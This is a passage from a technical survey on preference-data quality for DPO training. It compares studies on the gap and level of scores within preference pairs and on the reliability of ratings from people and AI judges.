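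Three of these studies start from Tülu 3 SFT, an open model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to follow instructions but not yet on preferences. The studies reach different conclusions, so the disagreement doesn't come from the starting model.

### Raising both responses together

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test the effect of quality level most directly. They gathered responses from 17 open models, including Tülu itself, and had Llama-3.1-70B score each one from 0 to 9. They then sorted preference pairs into three groups by the preferred response's score: 8 or above, exactly 7, and 6 or below. The groups had the same distribution of score gaps, so those with higher preferred scores also had higher dispreferred scores. They illustrate the contrast with a 9/7 pair and a 3/1 pair.

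Each training run used 30,000 pairs and one pass of plain DPO. Across six benchmarks, the model trained on high-scoring pairs scored an average of 9.35 points higher than the one trained on low-scoring pairs. The difference was 9.22 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17.1 on Arena-Hard. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-72B as the scorer, high-scoring pairs again produced the best model.

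This may show the harm of poor pairs more than the benefit of excellent ones. Tülu's own responses averaged 6.69 on the same scale, so even the preferred responses in the low group scored below the model's usual output. A second experiment better indicates what a developer would gain by filtering ordinary data. He and colleagues added their selection rules one at a time, with 14,000 pairs at each step. Requiring high scores raised the average over five benchmarks from 42.60 to 43.96.

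The groups may also have differed in their prompts. He et al. matched the gaps but don't mention matching the prompts. A prompt that never gets a response above 6 can only contribute to the low group, so some of the 9.35 points could come from training on clearer or easier prompts.

### Changing one response at a time

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, kept the prompts fixed. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they ranked five responses with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. They trained Tülu 3 SFT on different pairings of these responses and averaged the results over three runs.

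The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7% before training. The gaps and levels come from the average scores that Pan and colleagues report. Skywork's scores have no fixed range and are mostly negative here, so only the differences between them matter.

| Preferred | Dispreferred | Gap | Level | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | −4.74 | 36.5 |
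| Best | Low | 3.97 | −2.92 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | −2.56 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.29 | −2.08 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | −5.88 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | −6.36 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | −6.72 | 25.8 |

Improving the preferred response from "low" to "best" added 10.7 points. Replacing a "high" dispreferred response with the "worst" one added only 2.9, although this was a larger change in score. The results were similar on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, where the win rate rose from 15.2% to 20.9% as the preferred response improved and stayed between 19.2% and 20.9% as the dispreferred one varied.

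Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred response dominates. This can sound like a rival to the claims that level matters or that the gap matters, but it implies both. In the UltraFeedback runs, one extra point on the preferred response was worth about 2.7 points of win rate, and one extra point on the dispreferred response cost about 0.5. If effects simply add up, then:

- raising both responses by one point, which changes only the level, adds 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2 points;
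- raising the preferred response by half a point and lowering the other by half a point, which changes only the gap, adds 1.35 + 0.25 = 1.6 points.

The quality gap between the two responses would be all that matters only if their qualities had equal and opposite effects on the trained model. For only the pair's overall quality level to matter, the effects would have to be equal and in the same direction. If the effect comes mostly from one response, both the gap and the level matter.

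Two rows of the table support this directly. The best/low and low/worst pairings have almost the same gap (3.97 and 3.64), but best/low did 8.7 points better.

Pan and colleagues also built datasets to separate the effect of quality from the effect of the score gap within a pair. At a gap of about 3.5, raising the preferred response's average score from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. At a gap of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 increased the win rate from 21.3% to 28.4%. When they changed only the dispreferred responses, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 increased the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 increased it by 0.8.

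They report another comparison in which a wider gap adds 3.0 or 4.6 points, and they describe preferred quality as constant. The preferred scores actually differed by 1.44 points where the gain was 3.0 and by 0.58 where it was 4.6. At the rates implied by the previous comparisons, these differences could explain all of the smaller gain and between a third and a half of the larger one, so the runs with identical preferred responses are more reliable.

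The effect is also much clearer in chat than elsewhere. Across the seven UltraFeedback runs, accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% and showed no clear link to the preferred response's quality.

### Why the dispreferred response can matter so little

Pan and colleagues support their results with a formula for the model that DPO would reach with unlimited data. For a given prompt, let P⁺(y) be how often text y appears as the preferred response, and P⁻(y) how often as the dispreferred one. Assume the two responses in each pair are drawn independently.

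Take any two texts, a and b. The data contain a preferred to b with frequency P⁺(a)P⁻(b), and b preferred to a with frequency P⁺(b)P⁻(a). The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the observed share:

σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) = P⁺(a)P⁻(b) / [P⁺(a)P⁻(b) + P⁺(b)P⁻(a)]

Solving for the difference in implicit reward gives

r̂(a) − r̂(b) = log[P⁺(a)/P⁻(a)] − log[P⁺(b)/P⁻(b)]

So the implicit reward of each text is log[P⁺(y)/P⁻(y)] plus a prompt offset. Since the implicit reward is also β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], the trained model is

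π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [P⁺(y)/P⁻(y)]^(1/β)

Training multiplies the probability of each text by a power of the ratio of its frequency among preferred responses to its frequency among dispreferred responses. If a text is rare among the preferred responses, this ratio is usually small, and exactly how small makes little difference.

Suppose the preferred responses are excellent 60% of the time, good 38%, poor 1% and terrible 1%. The dispreferred responses are excellent 10% of the time and good 20%, and the remaining 70% are either mostly poor (60% poor, 10% terrible) or mostly terrible (10% poor, 60% terrible). If the reference model produces all four kinds equally often and β is 1, the trained model produces about 75% excellent and 24% good responses in both cases. Making the dispreferred responses much worse changes almost nothing, because training on the mostly poor ones already makes both poor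 and terrible responses rare.

The dispreferred responses matter more when they overlap with the preferred ones. DPO weights each text by the ratio of how often it appears as the preferred response to how often it appears as the dispreferred one, and at the usual β of 0.1 this ratio is raised to the tenth power. A 20% change in how often a good, common text appears as the dispreferred response therefore changes its weight about sixfold. If the preferred and dispreferred responses have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 for every text and DPO doesn't change the model.

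The independence assumption also fails for many datasets. For example, HSA-DPO's preferred responses are rewrites of the dispreferred ones, so the formula doesn't apply as it stands.

Pan and colleagues also analyze the case where the model generates new dispreferred responses as it trains. When the implicit rewards are small, DPO weights every pair by about one half. The average gradient of the log-likelihood over a model's own samples is exactly zero, so to a first approximation the dispreferred responses have no average effect on training, and DPO reduces to imitating the preferred responses with some restraint on drift. In their UltraFeedback test, this kind of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation.

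### Learning from pairs of weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training a strong model with DPO on pairs of weak responses can make it better. If DPO mostly imitated the preferred response, we would expect these pairs to make the model worse.

The simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings in place of quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 per response before training. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO training to prefer responses with three headings over those with two, it averaged 81.1. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and when both responses in each pair had three headings, the average was 6.1.

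Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect responses much better than the preferred ones after DPO. Their formula doesn't rule it out, though. Suppose the number of headings follows a bell curve around 3 in the preferred responses and around 2 in the dispreferred ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. For a response with n headings,

log[P⁺(n)/P⁻(n)] = n − 2.5

The ratio keeps growing beyond the range of the data. If the reference model's curve is centred on 5.9 with the same width, DPO with β at 0.1 moves the centre to 15.9. The direction of this shift is right, but its size is not. Responses with nine and eight headings would have produced the same shift, so only the gap between the two responses matters in this example.

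Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on a full training recipe. They trained Tülu 3 SFT on the prompts from its developers' preference dataset, pairing a small model's responses as preferred with an even smaller model's as dispreferred. The original dataset used responses from much larger models and had GPT-4o choose between them. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks, on which Tülu 3 SFT scored 57.2 before this training.

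| Source of preferred responses | Source of dispreferred responses | Score of the preferred source | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | – | 63.0 |

Training on the best weak pairs worked as well as training on the original data, although GPT-4o rated their preferred responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Tülu trained on these pairs scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, about twice the 17.8% of the model that wrote the preferred responses, so the quality of those responses did not set an upper limit on the quality of the trained model.

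To test the effect of the gap, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all the pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always preferring the larger model's response. Tülu's score after training rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. They then grouped the datasets by the source of the preferred responses and took the best result in each group. Performance improved until the preferred source was about as good as Tülu, then hardly improved further. The groups for larger models contained more datasets and so had more chances at a high result, so this comparison, if anything, understates the levelling-off.

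Training on two datasets in which both responses were good left the model worse than it was before. In both datasets, the preferred response came from a 72-billion-parameter model. The dispreferred response came from a 32-billion model in one and a 14-billion model in the other. The likelihood of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's usual output, because training then suppresses good behaviour. If so, pairs of high-quality responses can be bad training data when the two are close in quality.

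They also prove a result for a simple classifier. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's, and each one's strength is the cosine of the angle between its parameters and the correct ones, with 1 being perfect. If α₊ and α₋ are the strengths of the two teachers and α₀ is the student's, the useful part of the signal is

(α₊ − α₋)(1 − α₀²)

A student of strength 0.8 gets a signal of 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 from teachers of strength 0.3 and 0.1, and the same from teachers of strength 0.7 and 0.5, because only the gap between the teachers matters. The student improves if this signal outweighs the part of the teachers' errors that reinforces the student's own, and if training stops before the student learns the teachers' errors. The reinforcing part is usually small when there are many parameters. The theorem explains how weak pairs can help, but it applies to a linear classifier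 with two labels, which is much simpler than a language model.

### Pairs with equal scores

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a small experiment on pairs with no score gap. They chose 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had the same high score and 2,000 in which both had the same low score, then trained two models on each set with DPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1.

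| Model | Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 3.73 | 10.19 |
| Llama-3-8B | High-scoring | 2.68 | 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | Low-scoring | 2.88 | 7.58 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.39 | 1.24 |
| Mistral-7B | High-scoring | 4.20 | 2.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Low-scoring | 3.27 | 1.93 |

Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality has a slight positive effect, much weaker than the effect of the gap. But training on the low-scoring pairs gave slightly better results with Llama and slightly worse results with Mistral. The standard errors they report for comparable models range from about 0.4 to 1.3 points, so either difference could be due to chance.

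The experiment is also a poor test of whether level matters in ordinary data. If two responses have equal scores, the scores give no reason to prefer either one, so the preferred and dispreferred responses have roughly the same distribution. By the formula above, DPO should then leave the model roughly unchanged at any level. The experiment would therefore miss any benefit of high level that depends on the model having something to learn from the pair.

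Pang and colleagues give stronger evidence that the gap matters, but it has a different flaw. They trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three gap ranges, and the win rate rose as the gap widened. On a bounded scale, however, a wide gap requires a good preferred response. On a scale from 1 to 10, a gap of 8 requires a preferred score of 9 or 10, whereas a gap of 1 is possible with any preferred score from 2 up. Better preferred responses could therefore explain some of the increase in win rate.

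Their remedy for narrow gaps also ignores level. It uses DPO for most pairs, then trains the model to imitate the preferred response wherever the gap is below 0.5. On Llama, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.37% to 14.42% but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. The remedy treats a pair of 3s the same way as a pair of 9s, though by Viano and colleagues' argument, only imitating a response from the pair of 9s should help. Splitting the narrow-gap pairs by level would have tested that.

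### How poor the dispreferred response should be

Developers often sample several responses to a prompt and pair the best with the worst. In 2024, Khaki and colleagues compared this with pairing the best response with a random one. According to Pan and colleagues, the results were similar on several tasks.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* examines the choice of pair in more detail, with up to 400 samples per prompt. The full experiment tests all 21 pairings of seven reward positions on four models. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt and two choices of preferred response. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the prompt's rewards.

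| Dispreferred response | Preferred: highest reward | Preferred: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| μ − σ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| μ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| μ + σ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.42 | – |

Training worked best when the dispreferred response scored two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ). Using the worst response gave poor results, even though it had the widest gap from the preferred one. Moving the dispreferred response between μ − 2σ and μ changed the win rate by only 1 to 4 points, which fits the small effect that Pan and colleagues found, but choosing it from the extremes had a much larger effect.

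Pairing the highest- and lowest-reward responses gave the lowest training loss of the datasets compared, but not the best model. The proposed explanation is overfitting, perhaps because the worst of 400 samples is often an unusual failure from which the model learns little about ordinary mistakes. If the same is true of hallucinations, HSA-DPO's severity weighting may give more weight to less instructive pairs.

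The exact figure of two standard deviations is less certain. The final recipe in *Finding the Sweet Spot* approximates it with the lowest-scoring of five random samples, but if rewards are normally distributed, that response is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The recipe still worked well, as expected given how little the results vary in the middle of the table. The position is also relative to the other samples. A response at μ − 2σ might be perfectly good for an easy prompt, so the finding doesn't identify an absolute score that a dispreferred response should have.

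*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) gives another argument against terrible dispreferred responses. DPO's updates shrink once the model separates a pair, so the model may learn little from a trivially bad dispreferred response after early training.

Lee and colleagues trace many such responses to unclear prompts. They divided 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by quality and sampled several responses to each from a Llama model. For the better prompts, both the best and the worst samples had higher rewards. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt for which either of two sampled responses fell below a reward threshold, sampled new responses, and trained a model on the resulting data.

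With 32,000 prompts, rewriting the prompts raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate after DPO from 11.90% to 18.78% and Mistral-7B's from 12.95% to 14.60%. Discarding examples with a reward-based filter instead lowered the Llama result to 9.00%. These results suggest that a higher quality level can help, but rewriting also changes what the model learns to answer, although human evaluators judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept their core intent. The experiment therefore shows that better prompts help, but the quality level of the pairs may be only part of the reason.

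### Where the studies differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study changed when it changed quality.

| Study | How it varied quality | What changed as well | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Preferred score, with matched gaps | Dispreferred score, possibly prompts | Llama-3.1-70B, 0 to 9 |
| Pan and colleagues | Mostly one response at a time | Gap and level together | Skywork reward model |
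| Geng and colleagues | Size of the source models | Gap and level together | GPT-4o, 1 to 5 |
| Pang and colleagues | Both scores, with no gap | Possibly prompts | UltraFeedback ratings |
| *Finding the Sweet Spot* | Position among samples | Gap and level together | ArmoRM reward model |
| Lee and colleagues | Clarity of the prompt | Prompt and both responses | ArmoRM reward model |

Changing one score while fixing the other changes both the gap between the two scores and the level, which is their average. Lowering the dispreferred response's score from 7 to 1 while the preferred response stays at 9 widens the gap by 6 and lowers the level by 3. If the model improves, the wider gap must have helped more than the lower level hurt, but either effect could be large. If nothing changes, the two effects may have cancelled out. Level could therefore have a strong effect even though the dispreferred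 response has a weak one.

The scales also differ, so a gap of 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale can't be compared with a gap of 3.5 in Skywork's scores. Findings differ on which kind of scorer produces better pairs. He et al. got a model that was 1.4 points better on average with Llama-3.1-70B's scores than with scores from the Skywork model that Pan et al. used. But Pan et al. found that, on 10,000 prompts where Skywork disagreed with a language model acting as judge, training on Skywork's choices produced the better model.

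Quality relative to the model being trained may explain part of the conflict. In He and colleagues' low group, even the preferred responses were below Tülu's average, and Geng and colleagues also found that much weaker preferred responses limited the gains. Both results suggest that the preferred response should be at least about as good as the model's own responses. The results conflict less than the papers' headline claims, since one study compares poor responses with good ones and the other finds little further benefit once responses are good enough.

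That doesn't fully account for the results of Pan and colleagues, whose win rate still rose steeply from "high" to "best" preferred responses. The choice of test probably contributes, since Pan and colleagues found their large gains on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to open-ended requests, while Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks that mostly have checkable answers.

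The source of a response can matter as much as its score. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Tülu to prefer high-scoring responses from other models to its own low-scoring ones. Its average score on three benchmarks fell from about 16.9 to 15.88, whereas it rose to 29.39 when the preferred and dispreferred responses each came from a mix of sources. They suggest that the model learned superficial signs of which model wrote each response and suppressed its own style.

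Pan and colleagues also used Tülu's own responses as the dispreferred ones and got a large improvement, but they generated new responses during training, which may be why the outcomes differ. Training on a fixed dataset keeps penalizing text that the model no longer writes, whereas newly generated responses change along with the model.

### A crossed design

To separate the level from the gap, an experiment would have to vary each while holding the other fixed. None of these studies does this fully, although the matched-gap comparisons come close. On a ten-point scale, six datasets would be enough:

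| Gap | Level 7 | Level 5 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8/6 | 6/4 | 4/2 |
| 4 | 9/5 | 7/3 | 5/1 |

If only the gap matters, the three models in each row should perform alike, and if only the level matters, the two models in each column should perform alike. If only the preferred response matters, the order from best to worst should be 9/5, 8/6, 7/3, 6/4, 5/1 and 4/2. The grid would also show whether the effect of the gap depends on the level. For example, a small gap might be harmless between ordinary responses but harmful between excellent ones.

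All six datasets should use the same prompts, so each prompt needs responses at every score from 1 to 9. Many prompts will not have that range, and those that do may be unusual. A developer could widen the range by sampling from models of many sizes, but would then need to balance the sources and lengths of the responses across the datasets. Otherwise, the responses scored 9 might all come from one large model and those scored 1 from one small model.

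A second judge should score the responses to check the gaps and levels implied by the first judge's ratings. This judge should also score a sample of the starting model's own output. Repeating the experiment with a weaker and a stronger starting model would then show whether the effect depends on the quality level itself or on the level relative to the starting model.

Each dataset needs several training runs. In the AlpacaEval results of Pang and colleagues, the standard error of a single win rate is often about a point or more, so one run per dataset could miss differences as small as the 0.8 and 1.4 points that Pan and colleagues attribute to the gap. Three runs per dataset would total 18 for one starting model, fewer than the 21 datasets Geng and colleagues trained on.

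## How far absolute scores can be trusted

Comparing the datasets in the crossed design, or using a training method that depends on the level of a pair, requires an 8 to mean the same quality on every prompt and from every rater. Ratings often don't meet this requirement, but some of their errors matter much more than others.

### A model of rating errors

Suppose a rater gives a response of quality q the score

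s = q + b + e

where b is the rater's generosity, as before, here called the offset, and e is an independent error with variance σ². If the same rater scores both responses in a pair,

gap = (q⁺ − q⁻) + (e⁺ − e⁻)

level = (q⁺ + q⁻)/2 + b + (e⁺ + e⁻)/2

The offset shared by the two scores cancels in the gap between them, but their independent errors add up to a variance of 2σ². The level, which is the average of the two scores, keeps the whole offset, while the independent errors partly average out, leaving a variance of σ²/2.

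If the earlier rater, who marks everything 2 points too low, also makes independent errors of +0.5 and −0.5 on the 9/7 pair, the reported scores are 7.5 and 4.5. The gap is then 3 instead of 2, and the level is 6 instead of 8.

The table shows the typical size of these errors when independent errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

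| Who scores the pair | Error in the gap | Error in the level |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 1.41 | 1.66 |
| One rater, averaged over ten repeats | 0.45 | 1.52 |
| Ten raters, once each | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| A different rater for each response | 2.55 | 1.27 |

Asking the same rater to score a pair again makes the estimated gap much more precise but hardly improves the estimated level, because the rater's offset is the same each time. If the gap matters, one rater should score both responses. With a true gap of 2, one rater puts the responses in the wrong order about 8% of the time, compared with about 22% when a different rater scores each response.

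If a single AI judge scores a whole dataset, its tendency to score high or low shifts every score by the same amount. The scores can still separate good pairs from poor ones, but a fixed threshold such as "at least 7" will be too strict or too lenient.

The model leaves out errors that depend on the text, such as extra points for length or confident phrasing, which subtraction doesn't remove.

### Ratings and comparisons by people

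A developer can turn two ratings into a comparison by subtracting one from the other, but ratings contain everything that comparisons do only if people make the same errors either way. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* with seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers, such as the ages of people in photographs, or to compare two items at a time. They then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

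| Task | Error in direct comparisons (%) | Error in converted numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6 | 17 |
| Ages of people | 13 | 17 |
| Distances between cities | 17 | 20 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40 | 42 |
| Pitch of a sound | 20 | 29 |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44 | 42 |
| Relevance of search results | 31 | 35 |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, and the workers who gave numbers took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long. Each converted comparison used two numbers from the same worker, so a general tendency to guess high or low can't explain the difference. In terms of the model, giving numbers seems to produce larger independent errors. The evidence is weaker for taglines and search results because they have no correct answers, so the "errors" there are disagreements between workers.

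When Shah and colleagues pooled the judgements of five workers on three of the tasks, comparisons also recovered the true order better than numbers did. For distances, Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with numbers. The difference was smaller for sounds (0.51 and 0.30) and spelling (0.28 and 0.13).

They also prove that the error shrinks at the same rate for both methods as judgements accumulate. The better choice therefore depends on how noisy a single judgement is, not on how many items there are. But the proof fixes the true scores to sum to zero, because comparisons cannot reveal a shift shared by all items. The result therefore applies only to measuring relative quality, not the overall level of the scores.

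*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons can work together. The study used 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts for each category. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition, and also compared pairs of paintings on each aspect.

| Diagnostic | Comparisons | Ratings |
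|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the experts' rankings (Kendall's W) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Correlation between rankings from two halves of the panel | 0.836 | 0.757 |
| Correct ordering of paintings from high, medium and low tiers | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Agreement of each expert with the group's ranking | 0.787 | 0.694 |

Each expert made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which alone would make the rankings more stable. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the rankings' advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements.

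Comparisons gave an order but no scale. To get one, Zhao and colleagues chose paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on closely and used them as anchors. They then converted each painting's position in the comparison ranking, p, into a score:

score = 1 + 4σ(u·p + v)

Here σ is the logistic function, and u and v are constants that fit the anchors' ratings. Two ways of building the ranking gave scores that differed by 0.157 points on average with anchors and 0.282 without. The anchors therefore made the scale more stable, although both methods used the same anchors and would share any mistake in them.

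The method would not transfer directly from paintings to chatbot responses. The comparisons linked all the paintings in a category, so a few anchors were enough to place them. In ordinary preference data, each prompt has its own offset and would need its own anchor.

### When the same person gives different ratings

The error e can be very large. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI models, for texts that the same person had rated more than once. One annotator gave the same routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The annotator most likely had no real opinion of the reply but had to enter a number.

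That is an extreme case, but a second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how common such errors are. It contains ratings of how harmful various requests are. In 281 cases, the same person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. These percentages are rough because the cases come from only three pairs of requests.

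The raters' errors were also related to their strictness. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, a relationship the simple model leaves out because it treats offsets and independent errors as unrelated. Removing erratic raters to reduce noise would therefore also make the average rating stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that this filtering changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but they leave open whether it leads to better reward models.

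### Strictness in AI judges

AI judges can rank models almost identically and still give them different scores. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges grade 20 models' responses to 610 conversations about mental health. The judges checked each response against a list of criteria written by physicians, and its score was the share of available points it earned. Kendall's τ between the judges' rankings of the models ranged from 0.926 to 0.947. But the scores Gemini 2.5 Flash gave averaged 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524, while those GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave averaged 0.032 and 0.045 below it.

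Because of these differences, a developer with a fixed standard of 0.55 would pass 15 of the 20 models with Gemini as the judge, seven with GPT-4.1 and five with Claude.

Subtracting each judge's average strictness would remove most of the disagreement, but the judges also differ in how much of the scale they use. Gemini scored the best model 0.095 higher than GPT-4.1 did and the worst model 0.148 higher, so the gap between the two models is 0.42 on Gemini's scale and 0.475 on GPT-4.1's. Even gaps between scores are therefore not quite comparable between judges.

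The judges' close agreement on the order of the models is also limited evidence that their scores are reliable enough for training. Each model's score is an average over 610 conversations, which removes most of the independent error. But preference learning uses scores of single responses, and judges could disagree much more about those.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, judge 232 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. One method rated each abstract from 1 to 10, and another compared pairs of abstracts and computed Elo ratings from the results. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.422 for the 1-to-10 ratings and 0.410 for the pairwise comparisons.

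The ratings were 2.13 points too high on average, however, and 97% of them fell between 6 and 8. With 6 as the acceptance threshold, direct rating rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. Elo rejected 66.4% of them, partly because Huang and Zhou had stretched its results to fill the scale from 1 to 10.

They then moved each method's threshold so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers. On all 11,513 submissions, this raised direct rating's chance-corrected agreement with reviewers from 0.004 to 0.112, slightly above Elo's 0.079. So the main fault of the direct ratings was their position on the scale rather than how they ranked the papers. However, the correction requires knowing the true rejection rate, and the result was still poor compared with a single human reviewer's 0.341.

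Repeated ratings of the same paper also varied considerably. Differences between papers accounted for only about 42% of the variation in single ratings. If the rating errors were independent, averaging three ratings per paper would raise that share to about 68%.

### What changes when an AI judge sees both responses

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that AI judges are easier to distract when they compare answers than when they rate them separately, even though people make fewer errors when they compare. They took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the dispreferred one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. On average across four open models, the rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and in about 9% when it rated them separately.

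Another experiment used formatting rules that a program could check. Two responses that followed all of a prompt's rules counted as equally good, even if one was more assertive. When rating them separately, the judges gave both the same rating in 85% to 93% of cases, but they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When a response broke one or two rules, making it more assertive made the judges much less likely to recognise it as worse in a comparison but hardly changed their separate ratings.

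Ratings may resist distraction partly because they are coarse. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score will ignore relevant differences as well as irrelevant ones. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 could rate responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and about two-thirds of the comparisons between responses to the same prompt were ties.

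On 7,000 pairs, choosing by separate ratings achieved 21.1% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved, compared with 61.2% for direct comparison. In many of the pairs where the separate ratings tied, the reference scores favoured one response, and direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time. The 7,000 pairs include 500 very easy ones, which inflate the results. Direct comparison also did not always help when the judge had to choose among four responses.

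The two studies are consistent, because comparison makes an AI judge more sensitive to small differences. That helps when the differences are real, as in most of Landesberg's pairs, and hurts when they are a matter of style, as in Tripathi and colleagues' rewrites.

A comparison can also turn almost no difference into a definite verdict. Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its usual verdict on that pair. When the judges rated the responses separately, the average gap between the two responses in a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. But the two sets of responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room for a larger gap.

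Landesberg's results also complicate the error model, because they show that gaps between ratings can be less reliable than levels. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 within prompts. The judge was better at identifying which prompts had good responses than which response to a prompt was best. This can happen because one judge rated everything, so its offset was constant, and because 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. A gap may contain less error than a level and still be less reliable if the true gaps are small.

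This pattern will not hold everywhere. The human ratings that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used hardly varied between prompts. Landesberg also took the reference scores from an earlier project without checking how the scoring handles different prompts, so some of the agreement on level could come from a bias that the scores and the judge share.

### Rubrics, answer keys and yes/no questions

A rubric, or list of explicit criteria, might make different judges use a scale in the same way. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six configurations of two AI models graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges accounted for 0.2%. The judges' average strictness differed by only about 2% of full marks.

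The experiment then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Reliability here is the share of variation that reflects differences between the answers.

| What the judge received | Reliability | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Giving judges the official answer accounted for nearly all the improvement in their scoring, and the criteria added almost nothing. When judges had neither, they gave higher scores and found it harder to tell answers apart, except on questions they could solve themselves, such as one in mathematics. These findings rest on only five of the twelve questions, the ones where judges gave clearly different scores to different answers.

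The lack of an official answer may explain why the HealthBench-Psych judges differed in strictness even though they had detailed criteria. An examiner can check a chemistry answer against the official one, but has to judge whether a reply to an anxious person shows enough empathy. The studies also used different judges, so this may not be the only reason.

Many preference pairs resemble the conversations about mental health more than the chemistry question. Lin's judges scored the examination essays within 0.04 of each other under every version of the rubric. The models may have written equally good essays, or the judges may have been unable to detect the differences. The study used no human markers, so its results don't show which explanation is correct.

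In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) replace the scale with yes/no questions about specific qualities, such as whether a response is accurate or its code is readable. They argue that people disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and that a single boundary leaves less room for disagreement. To build the training data, they used a language model to extract such questions and their answers from people's written comments on responses. They discarded the 13.8% of answers that were "partially", then kept a quality only if all the annotators had mentioned something similar. This reduced 1.2 million items to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked whether a sample of the items reflected the comments, and their majority verdict matched the extracted item in 88.9% of cases. This check does not establish whether the comments themselves were right.

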